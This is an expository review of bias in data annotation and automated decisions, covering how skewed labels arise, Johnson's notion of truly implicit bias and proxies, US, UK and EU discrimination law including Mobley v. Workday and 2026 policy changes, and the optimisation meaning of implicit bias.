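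### Beliefs that annotators state openly

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) investigated whether annotators' beliefs affect their labels. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and filled in questionnaires. In another, 173 people each rated a portion of 571 posts. The measure of racist beliefs covered resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

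Some posts were hostile to Black people without using slurs, such as one asking why there is no white history month. In the first study, annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (correlation of −.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (correlation of .53).

This looks mostly like conscious disagreement. Someone who says on a questionnaire that racial inequality is not a problem will probably also say that the post about white history month is not racist. They could still underestimate how much their views affect a particular label, but the study did not test that.

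The results for posts in African American English were much weaker. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated at only .09 with rating these posts as racist and had no significant link with rating them as offensive. In the second, conservatives rated the posts as more racist and more offensive, but the link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings just missed significance. Black and White annotators did not differ, though the researchers had expected them to. These studies provide only slight evidence that annotators' racism explains the bias against the dialect.

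In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) studied stereotypes about the people a post mentions. They asked 857 Americans to rate eight groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. The participants then labelled 56 posts from Gab, a social network, as hate speech or not. The researchers had picked posts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so stereotypes could affect the labels more than they would in obvious cases.

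Participants rated groups' intelligence on a scale from 1 to 8 and applied 3% more hate labels for each extra point, or about 23% more over the whole scale. How warm they considered a group made no significant difference. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that annotators neglect attacks on groups they regard as incompetent. The researchers note that the results do not directly explain the effects of implicit bias, since participants stated these stereotypes themselves.

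The full set of 27,665 Gab posts, labeled by 18 trained annotators, showed the opposite pattern. The researchers used word embeddings to score how strongly language associates each group with competence. Posts that mentioned higher-scoring groups were less likely to have a hate label. The annotators' training might explain the reversal, but Gab's users might also attack lower-scoring groups more.

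Classifiers trained on these posts also raised more false alarms about groups stereotyped in language as cold and incompetent. This is weak evidence that the classifiers learned prejudice from annotators, because the researchers measured errors against the majority label, and a classifier that perfectly reproduced prejudiced labels would have made no errors.

In a supplement to an earlier version, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, also report on annotators' implicit associations. Each participant took one of eight IATs, with about 150 people per test. Those with a stronger implicit bias against a group applied more hate labels to posts that mentioned it. The coefficient was 0.09 in a model of counts, which means about 9% more labels for each point on the IAT, since e^0.09 ≈ 1.09. (The supplement gives 0.1%,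 apparently by mistake.)

Annotators who rated a group as less intelligent labeled posts attacking it as hateful less often, while those with a stronger IAT bias against a group did so more often. Negative associations may make a post seem more hostile, or the IAT may partly measure knowledge that a group is often attacked. Neither explanation requires annotators to be unaware of their associations, and the IAT does not show that they are.

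Confusion about label categories can look like political bias. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), online workers labelled misogynistic tweets, and left-leaning workers agreed with the experts' labels 68.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for centrists and 53.6% for right-leaning workers. But workers in general struggled with the detailed categories. Only 9 of 38 labels matched for tweets that experts had classed as threats and violent abuse.

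### Guesses about people in pictures

Annotators also add details that the images don't show. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) documents many such details in a collection of over 30,000 photographs with five captions each. In one photograph, a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed look at each other. Two of the five captions describe him as her boss, and a third describes a manager talking to an employee. In other captions, annotators guess at people's ethnicity, their relationships, or their reasons for doing something.

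*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found similar guesses in Dutch and German captions, which often describe a woman with an infant as the infant's mother.

Stereotypes may also affect what annotators leave out. Among pictures of babies, at least one caption mentioned ethnicity for 4 of the 36 Black babies, 3 of the 66 Asian babies and 5 of the 504 White babies. Annotators seem to have treated White as the default, although the comparison rests on only 12 babies whose ethnicity was mentioned.

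Nobody measured these annotators' attitudes or asked whether they knew they were guessing. They may have known, since they had to describe a picture without any information about its context. Vague instructions explain why they guessed, but not why they guessed that the man was the boss. That guess probably came from a stereotype, whether or not they were aware of it. Van Miltenburg notes that a caption mentioning a "girls basketball game" may just be detailed, while one saying that a boy is eating pie "without utensils" shows that the writer expected him to use them.

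In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) gave participants a task that consisted entirely of guessing. The 98 participants, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, each looked at 14 portraits and estimated the income of the person in each one on a scale from low to high. They also rated the people in the portraits on traits such as warmth, competence and status.

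The portrait's ethnicity had the largest effect on estimated income, with a partial eta squared of .27. Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. It was .17 for the portrait's sex and .14 for the annotator's own ethnicity. Annotators from different groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked the ethnicities, although the team's previous study, *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023), had found such a difference.

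These results show that annotators used ethnicity and sex to estimate income, which is unsurprising because they had only a face to judge from. They may have done so deliberately. The analysis compares the estimates with one another, not with the incomes that the people in the portraits reported, so it doesn't distinguish prejudice from accurate beliefs about group averages.

In a second task, Haliburton and colleagues asked 210 people to draw boxes around objects in ten images from a dataset for self-driving cars. Accuracy again varied with the annotators' ethnicity. Stereotypes have little to do with drawing boxes, so differences in equipment or experience are more plausible explanations. A difference between groups of annotators is therefore not in itself evidence of social bias.

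### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a skewed set of labels predicts something different:

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Missing context | Labels change when annotators learn who wrote a post or what a phrase means |
| Vague instructions | The skew shrinks when the rules become more precise |
| Ordinary error | Annotators often change their answers when they label an item again, in no consistent direction |
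| Conscious disagreement | Annotators repeat their answers and defend them |
| Unconscious bias | Annotators treat matching items differently, sincerely deny that the group mattered, and continue even when they are trying to be fair |

*Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) proposes measuring bias within the labelling work itself. Questionnaires alert workers that someone is evaluating them, and the paper notes that researchers have questioned the Implicit Association Test (IAT). The paper instead uses counterfactual queries, which change the group and keep everything else the same. For instance, a worker might label an insult aimed at Christians and, days later, the same insult aimed at Muslims.

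If the two labels consistently differ, the worker is biased, but not necessarily unconsciously. To test whether the bias is unconscious, researchers would also need to ask workers what influenced each label, then reveal the comparison and reward consistency to see whether the difference persists. None of the annotation studies described above took all these steps. Dialect is harder to test this way because translating a tweet can change its tone. It is better to keep the tweet the same and vary what workers know about it, as Sap and colleagues did in 2019.

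*K-HATERS* used a less direct measure of annotators' hidden tendencies: six questions that test whether people override a tempting wrong answer. The hypothesis was that low scorers would produce "biased and noisy" labels, a phrase that combines prejudice with carelessness.

*Giving Robots a Voice* (2024) adapted the IAT by asking participants whether a picture of a man or a woman better fitted a word. This version records which picture people choose, whereas the standard IAT sets the correct answer in advance and measures how long people take to give it.

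### How well the remedies work

The evidence is strongest for giving annotators context, because the 2019 experiment changed only what they knew. The added context reduced the share of dialect tweets that they thought could offend someone from 42.5% to 30.1%. But the result does not show that the more lenient labels were right, and a company may not know an author's dialect or race.

Clearer guidelines help less than one might expect. *Annotators with Attitudes* points out that several datasets with detailed definitions of toxicity still show bias against African American English. The annotators of the Gab posts had a coding manual and had to pass a test of about 30 messages, yet they often disagreed. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of pairs of annotators who gave different labels:

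d = (hate labels × other labels) / number of pairs

With three annotators, a two-to-one vote gives (2 × 1) / 3, or 0.67. The median for posts that the majority labelled as hate was also 0.67, so little more than a bare majority of annotators supported a typical hate label.

Guidelines seem more likely to help when annotators are guessing at facts. *REVISE* (2020), which describes a tool for finding bias in image datasets, reports that annotators appear to infer gender from the setting when they can't tell it from the person. It recommends giving annotators clearer guidance and removing gender labels from images where nobody could tell the person's gender.

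Recruiting a wider range of annotators brings in more points of view, but doesn't remove stereotypes that most people share. Black and White annotators gave similar ratings to African American English, and the ethnicity of the person in a portrait affected income estimates even though the pool of annotators was evenly balanced across seven groups. Diversity of political views may matter more for labeling hate speech, since annotators' ratings correlate strongly with their beliefs.

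Most datasets combine several annotators' labels by majority vote. If six of ten annotators call a tweet offensive, it is labeled "offensive" and the other four opinions are discarded. Sap's and Mostafazadeh Davani's teams both argue for keeping the disagreement, for example by training the classifier to predict 0.6. This preserves more information, but someone still has to decide whether 0.6 is enough to remove a tweet. It also doesn't correct a bias that all the annotators share. Van Miltenburg worries about this case, in which stereotypes are so widespread that the data are "consistently biased".

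Developers can also change the training instead of the labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses an adversarial method to discourage a classifier from relying on signs of dialect. The method does not require anyone to know why the labels were skewed.

### Preference ratings and models as annotators

When raters in alignment training choose between two answers, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

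P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Suppose that raters pick an answer in standard English over an equally good one in dialect 55% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score the standard answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training then makes the language model favour answers with high scores, with a penalty of weight β for departing from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this multiplies the odds of the standard answer by e^(0.20/β). If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.1, the language model will then give the standard answer about 88% of the time.

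The numbers are invented, but they show how a slight preference among raters could become a strong one in a model. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) describes a similar risk in a dataset where annotators compared people's personalities two at a time. The comparisons contained gender and ethnicity biases, and the method of converting the comparisons into scores may have magnified those biases.

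It is even harder to infer a rater's attitudes from a preference rating than from a hate speech label. A rater who chooses a response in standard English over one in another dialect may dislike that dialect, may not have noticed it, or may be following the company's guidelines.

Language models now do some of this labelling. They are cheap and fairly consistent, but their consistency makes bias harder to notice because there are fewer disagreements to reveal it. Their mistakes may also fall mostly in one direction, as Arcuschin and colleagues found when they used a model to check written reasoning.

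Using several models instead of one may not help if they share a bias. The three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested were all biased against African American English. Naming the dialect, the remedy that worked for people, does not reliably work for models. It made two of the three more biased when they compared tweets side by side.

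## How implicit bias differs from explicit discrimination: rules, proxies and intent

A shop that puts up a sign saying "No women need apply" discriminates explicitly in every sense. It states its rule, the rule names the group, and the owner means to keep women out. Automated decisions often have some of these features without the others, so it helps to consider each separately. A rule can be stated or unstated. It can name a group or use a proxy, a feature such as a postcode that carries information about group membership without naming it. The people responsible may or may not intend the disadvantage the rule causes.

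### Three contrasts and four cases

From 2009 to 2021, many American laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A low result means poor function, and patients start to accumulate time on the transplant waiting list at 20 or below. The multiplier raised a Black patient's result from 18 to about 20.9, so that patient did not yet qualify. The published equation explicitly included race, but its developers had added the term to make the estimates more accurate, not to keep Black patients off the list.

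A lender might demand larger deposits in certain postcodes. This rule is stated as openly as the kidney equation, but it doesn't mention race. One lender may have picked the postcodes because Black people live there, and another because borrowers there had often defaulted. Their written rules could be identical, so a reader can't tell from the wording what either lender intended.

If a firm's recruiters favoured men, a model trained on their past hiring decisions can learn that preference without anyone writing a rule, by using whatever in the records tends to go with being a man. In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), Gabbrielle Johnson mentions a related early program at St George's, a London medical school. It screened applicants by imitating the choices of the admissions staff, and a 1988 report described how it unfairly rejected women and people with names that did not sound European.

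A language model that reads a name on an application follows no stated rule about race, and its instructions may even forbid discrimination. The name is a proxy for race, but inside the model the distinction between using a proxy and using race itself can disappear, because the model may infer the applicant's race from the name and represent it in its activations, as Karvonen and Marks found in open models.

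| Case | Is the rule stated? | Does it name the group? | Does anyone intend the disadvantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney equation with a race term | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lender that uses postcodes | Yes | No | Depends on why the lender chose them |
| Model trained on tainted hiring records | No | Only if the records include gender or race | The developers probably don't, but the recruiters may have |
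| Language model that sees a name | No | No, but the model may infer the group | Probably not |

None of the four cases matches the sign in the shop window, so calling a case "explicit" or "implicit" conveys little unless the speaker specifies which column they mean.

Intention also differs from awareness, though people often confuse the two. A lender may know that its postcode rule hurts Black applicants and keep the rule because it is profitable, without aiming to hurt them. Psychologists who define implicit bias as unconscious would not count this as implicit, and American courts would not count it as intentional.

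### A bias with no stereotype in the code

Johnson argues that a program can be biased without containing a belief or rule such as "old people are bad with computers".

The argument rests on a simple learning algorithm called k-nearest neighbours. The program stores examples that someone has already labelled. When a new case arrives, it finds the k stored examples closest to it and gives the new case the label that most of them have. With length and width as features, the method can tell skis from snowboards. Johnson then imagines an engineer who uses it to predict, from age alone, whether somebody is good with computers. In this version with invented numbers, the new person is 70 and k is 5:

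| Age of stored example | Good with computers? | Distance from 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | Yes | 1 |
| 66 | No | 4 |
| 74 | No | 4 |
| 63 | No | 7 |
| 79 | No | 9 |
| 52 | Yes | 18 |
| 38 | Yes | 32 |
| 27 | Yes | 43 |

Four of the five nearest examples are bad with computers, so the program puts the new person in that category. It does this only by subtracting and counting. The code contains no reference to old people, and the same code could sort skis. Yet the program treats a 70-year-old just as it would if an engineer had written the stereotype into it. Johnson calls biases like this "truly implicit".

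That is another meaning of "implicit", besides the ones psychologists use. It concerns whether the system represents the stereotype at all, not how researchers measure the bias or whether anyone is aware of it. Johnson says that Corneille and Hütter's survey of meanings largely leaves it out.

The stored examples can be skewed this way for several reasons. The engineer may have collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home to use social media. Whoever labelled the examples may have been prejudiced. Or the examples may be accurate, because older people in that society do have more trouble with computers, perhaps because they have had less chance to learn. Johnson finds this last possibility the most interesting and suspects that it explains many real cases. In those cases, better sampling and more careful labelling would not remove the skew.

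### Three colleagues and Jan

Johnson thinks that people's biases can work the same way. Three academics might each step in to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video call. One's stated reason is that Jan is elderly and elderly people are bad with computers. This is an ordinary explicit bias, because the stereotype is a premise in the academic's reasoning.

Another academic can give no reason, and sincerely reports that elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. An unconscious belief would explain the behaviour, but so would a process like k-nearest neighbours, in which the academic has no such belief and Jan simply reminds them of people they have met, most of whom needed help.

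The last of the three hardly thinks about age. This academic knows that Jan trusts Fox News, a television channel whose typical viewer is in their sixties, and concludes that Jan needs help. Anyone who reasons this way will treat many elderly people as bad with computers without ever connecting age to computer skill.

When someone behaves in a biased way but sincerely denies being biased, psychologists and the public tend to infer that the person holds a stereotype without knowing it. Johnson's example shows that the same behaviour can occur without such a stereotype. The example is hypothetical, so whether many people's biases work this way remains an empirical question.

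The argument needs some adjusting for language models. A program that stores eight ages cannot express a stereotype, but a language model can write "old people are bad with computers" on request, so in some sense it contains the stereotype. That doesn't mean that the stereotype produces the model's decision about a particular applicant. Finding that the model represents the applicant's race wouldn't show this either, because representing a person's race is different from representing a generalisation about a race.

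Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) gives the example of Mary, whose applications to study mathematics fail at three universities. Her evaluator at the first, Mr. T, has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at logic. Ms. O, at the second, believes in equality but feels, for reasons she can't articulate, that Mary is less suitable. At the third, Mary is rejected by a program called MatGPT, which was trained on data about which past students went on to successful careers. In each case, the fact that Mary is a woman leads to the conclusion that she doesn't belong. Philosophers have tended to treat Mr. T as the standard example of bias. On that view, one can find out whether people are biased by asking them, but this method would miss the bias in Ms. O and MatGPT.

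### The proxy problem

A developer can't delete a stereotype that no line of code contains. The developer can withhold a sensitive feature, such as an applicant's race, but the model can then use whatever correlates with race, which Johnson calls the "proxy problem."

A hypothetical example shows how much of the pattern can survive. A lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. 800 of the Black applicants and 200 of the White applicants live in the north of the city, and the other 200 Black and 800 White applicants live in the south. In both districts, loan officers have so far approved 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants. A model learns to predict the officers' decisions, and the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%.

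If the model uses race, it predicts a 40% chance of approval for every Black applicant and 60% for every White one. If it uses only the district, it predicts the average approval rate there, which is (800 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.6) / 1,000, or 44%, in the north and 56% in the south.

| Who decides | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
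| Model that knows race | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Model that knows only the district | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

Withholding race reduces the gap from 100 points to 60, still three times the gap in the officers' own decisions. This is partly because the cut-off turns a moderate difference in predicted chances into approval for one district and rejection for the other. A real model would also have many more features than the district, and together they might identify race much more accurately.

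Johnson's real example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It did not receive defendants' race, but it did receive other information that, taken together, correlated with race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of White defendants. Proxies may not explain all of this difference. As Johnson points out, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score cannot be equally well calibrated for both and also give both the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who don't. Some inequality of errors would therefore remain even in a score that used no proxies for race.

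A developer could also remove the proxies, but Johnson argues that the more thoroughly this is done, the less accurate decisions are likely to become. In Johnson's example, a philosophy department judges applicants by their publications without seeing their names. Women write about 14% to 16% of papers in philosophy journals but make up about 25% of philosophy faculty, so this apparently neutral standard puts them at a disadvantage. Yet publications seem relevant to an academic job, and a committee that ignored them would know less about its candidates. Johnson concludes that no purely algorithmic solution exists.

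How much accuracy is at stake depends on what the model predicts. In the lender example, the district has no bearing on whether anyone will repay. Removing it would make the model worse at predicting the officers' decisions, but those decisions are the problem, so the loss is no reason to keep it. If the model predicted actual repayments, and people in the north had lower incomes because local employers discriminated against them, the district would help predict repayment and removing it would make the model less accurate. Johnson makes the related point that "accuracy" in the case of the philosophers means agreement with measures of academic success that the same history has shaped.

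Another option is to give the model the sensitive feature to counteract the proxies. Johnson is sympathetic to this idea but leaves it for future work. Oddly, it would mean correcting a truly implicit bias with an explicit rule about race.

### Whether the algorithm can be at fault

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets and so sidesteps the disputed question of whether algorithms themselves can be biased. Many computer scientists say they can't. When a tool for sharpening photographs turned a blurred Barack Obama into a White man, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data is biased.

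Stinson's counterexample is alphabetical order. In the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of White people. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order, but there were not enough teachers. The classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and most of the children whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was accurate, so the disadvantage came from the use of alphabetical order rather than from errors in the data.

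Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where nearly all of the roughly 80 students with Z surnames were Asian, again because of alphabetical order. The hall was as good as the others, so the sorting did no harm. On this view, alphabetical sorting is neither fair nor unfair in the abstract, but it can be unfair for a particular task.

The objection is sound but limited, and Johnson's algorithm supports it. If the engineer had set k to 1 instead of 5, the program would have looked only at the 71-year-old and classed the new person as good with computers, even though the data were the same. But the Toronto case fits Johnson's account better than Stinson allows, since the initial of a surname is a proxy in Johnson's sense, and the trouble comes from applying a neutral procedure to an uneven world. Johnson and Stinson disagree mainly about which part of that combination to call "biased".

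Bias can also enter before there is any dataset or algorithm, when somebody decides what to predict. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss universities that build models of "student success". Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year and then catch up. A model that measures success by first-year grades will count against them in admissions, while one that uses second-year grades may not. If the university instead used the first-year model to decide whom to support, it could work in minority students' favour.

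Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Tracing a bias to the data does not establish whether the people who collected it were careless, and well-meaning coders can still produce a biased model. Lawyers have to settle who is responsible, and they use categories that predate machine learning.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

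Disparate treatment requires intent, but not hostility. In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled against a battery manufacturer that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead, even though the company said it wanted to protect their future children. The policy counted as disparate treatment because it openly treated women differently based on their sex.

A standard example of disparate impact is Alabama's old rule that prison guards had to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Nobody had to prove that the state intended to discriminate against women, because the rule excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men, and the state could not show that the job required it.

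Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst applied these categories to machine learning in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) and concluded that much biased software would escape both. They describe several ways a model can disadvantage a group: through the choice of what to predict, tainted labels, unrepresentative samples, features that describe some groups less well than others, and proxies. None of these requires intent, so disparate treatment law will rarely apply. The exception is when an employer uses a model to hide deliberate discrimination, which Barocas and Selbst call masking.

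Disparate impact looks more promising for applicants because it depends on effects, though employers can defend a practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Developers build models to predict things employers care about, such as sales or how long people stay, so evidence that a model does this well provides much of that defence. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally good alternative that does less harm, but this is difficult without access to the model or its data.

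Correcting the model can also create a legal problem. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had committed disparate treatment when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better. Barocas and Selbst worry that an employer who adjusts a model's scores by race could also be committing disparate treatment. Johnson mentions using race openly to counteract proxies, but this would be harder to defend in an American court than using the proxies.

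### Mobley v. Workday

Judges have had few chances to test these arguments on screening software. The most important ruling so far is *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through software from Workday, which screens applicants for other firms, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

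Workday asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could amount to a valid claim. Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead because Mobley had identified a specific practice (the screening software), a disparity, and enough reason to suspect that the software caused the disparity, including the number and timing of the rejections.

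Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but under earlier rulings, showing that an employer knew a policy hurt a group does not establish that the employer intended the harm. The same reasoning would apply to the lender that keeps a profitable postcode rule while knowing whom it hurts.

Lin also accepted that software might infer an applicant's race and age from other information. Mobley's résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men. So the court found it plausible both that Workday's tools could detect protected traits and that nobody at Workday intended the tools to discriminate.

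Two of the ruling's hypothetical cases illustrate these contrasts. In one, a vendor secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The rule is unstated and works through a proxy, but it is intentional discrimination because the vendor chose the proxy to exclude people by race. In the other, an employer sorts a spreadsheet by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The employer discriminates explicitly, but the company that made the spreadsheet program is not liable because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. In Lin's view, Workday could be liable because employers had allegedly handed that decision to its software.

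### Direct and indirect discrimination

British and EU law draw a similar distinction but put the boundary in a different place. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably "because of" a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination is applying to everyone a rule that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU equality directives use much the same definitions. An employer can justify indirect discrimination but generally can't justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age.

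Direct discrimination in Britain does not require an intention to discriminate. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1990, a council let people of pensionable age swim for free. Pensionable age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Peter James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the judges found direct sex discrimination because pensionable age itself differed by sex. In a 1999 case, the House of Lords held that race can be the reason for a decision even when the decision-maker doesn't realise it.

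Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth build on these cases in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). Most lawyers had assumed that biased algorithms discriminate indirectly, if at all, because they apply the same procedure to everyone. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that some discriminate directly, even if nobody intended it. An algorithm can do this by using a criterion so closely tied to a characteristic that it amounts to the same thing, as pensionable age did in the council's case. Amazon, for instance, abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down graduates of two women's colleges, a penalty that falls only on women. An algorithm can also discriminate directly by learning from prejudiced human decisions. If a manager's unconscious bias would make a rejection direct discrimination, it would be strange for the same bias to count as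 indirect discrimination because a model had learned it from the manager's records.

The argument is persuasive for near-perfect proxies, but most proxies are less exact. In the invented city, a fifth of the people in the northern district are White, and they lose their loans too. A model that combines hundreds of weak clues may track race closely even if each clue is only weakly related to it. It isn't clear how closely the combination must track race before a court would treat it as race.

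EU case law gives some guidance on postcodes as proxies. An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa had put meters six metres up, out of reach, in a mainly Roma district, but at about eye level elsewhere. A woman who was not Roma herself complained, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice said that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. A judge can look for such reasons in a company's letters and testimony. For a model that learned to treat a district differently, the nearest equivalent is the history of its training data.

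### Why neither pair matches explicit and implicit bias

It is tempting to equate disparate treatment or direct discrimination with explicit bias, and disparate impact or indirect discrimination with implicit bias. The cases above rule this out:

| | Someone's group affects how they are treated | A neutral rule has unequal results |
|---|---|---|
| Openly stated | The battery maker's ban on fertile women | Alabama's height and weight rule |
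| Not stated | Tom, who marks down applicants with Black-sounding names without knowing it | A model that learns to favour hobbies more common among men |

The table's columns show the legal distinction, and its rows separate stated from unstated bias. Alabama's rule was published, and it would have had the same effect if nobody in the state had been biased. Tom's bias is entirely implicit, but in Britain it is still direct discrimination. American courts have been less consistent about cases like Tom's, although a federal appeals court held in 1999 that disparate treatment includes decisions based on unthinking stereotypes as well as deliberate ones.

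A test of implicit bias in a model therefore proves very little in law. A high score on the Word Association Test does not show that the model treated anyone differently or that a particular practice harmed a group. Experiments that change only the name on an application are much closer to what a court needs, since they show whether the characteristic, or a cue to it, changed the outcome. They still do not show intent, which American law requires for disparate treatment.

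### The law in late 2026

Disparate impact is the American legal category best suited to unintended bias, and the federal government is abandoning it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sought to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

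On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In its view, employers who feared liability for unequal results felt pressure to hire by race to even them out. Under the opinion, an employer can defend a hiring test by showing that it is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose. Applicants must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce it. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage that describes disparate impact as a way "to smoke out intentional discrimination", with liability only where the figures strongly suggest intent.

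Treating unequal results as evidence of a hidden motive would be a drastic change for machine learning, because there may be no motive behind a model trained on tainted records. A severe but unintended bias would then fall outside both categories, a wider gap than the one Barocas and Selbst described.

However, the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. People can still bring private claims and claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms. An employer that stops checking its software for unintended bias may therefore face less risk of federal enforcement but the same risk of lawsuits from rejected applicants.

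Other agencies moved in the same direction. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July the Education Department said it would treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines that tell employers how to justify a selection test with unequal results. The withdrawal is projected to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

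Mobley's case has continued because it is a private lawsuit. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. In June 2026, she allowed claims under California law to proceed, as well as a claim that Workday's software can weed out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This reply does not answer the proxy claim, because an unbroken employment record also looks like a qualification. Workday also says it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, which is more relevant to the claim.

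On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to refuse to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because the people who join such a lawsuit are mostly those whose applications failed. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

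A model can still use proxies for a protected trait that is withheld from it, and the missing data makes the resulting bias harder to prove. In the filings, Workday says that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to examine training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Developers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary for this purpose, subject to safeguards. These duties apply whether or not anyone intends to discriminate, and whether the model uses a named trait or a proxy. The Act does not redefine discrimination, so the dispute about whether a biased algorithm discriminates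 directly or indirectly remains a matter for equality law. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties for hiring and credit systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

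## The other "implicit bias": which solution a training algorithm prefers

Machine learning researchers also use "implicit bias" for something unrelated to stereotypes, intent or social groups. A model often has many settings that fit its training data equally well, and the training method leads to some rather than others. This bias is implicit because it isn't written into the stated objective. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, 2018) describes it as "capacity control not directly specified in the objective". A developer can apply the same kind of control explicitly by adding a penalty for large weights to the objective.

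Neural networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then give zero training error, and most of those would do badly on new data. But training tends to find settings that do well, even without an explicit regularization penalty. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports that researchers believe a key reason is implicit bias, the training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

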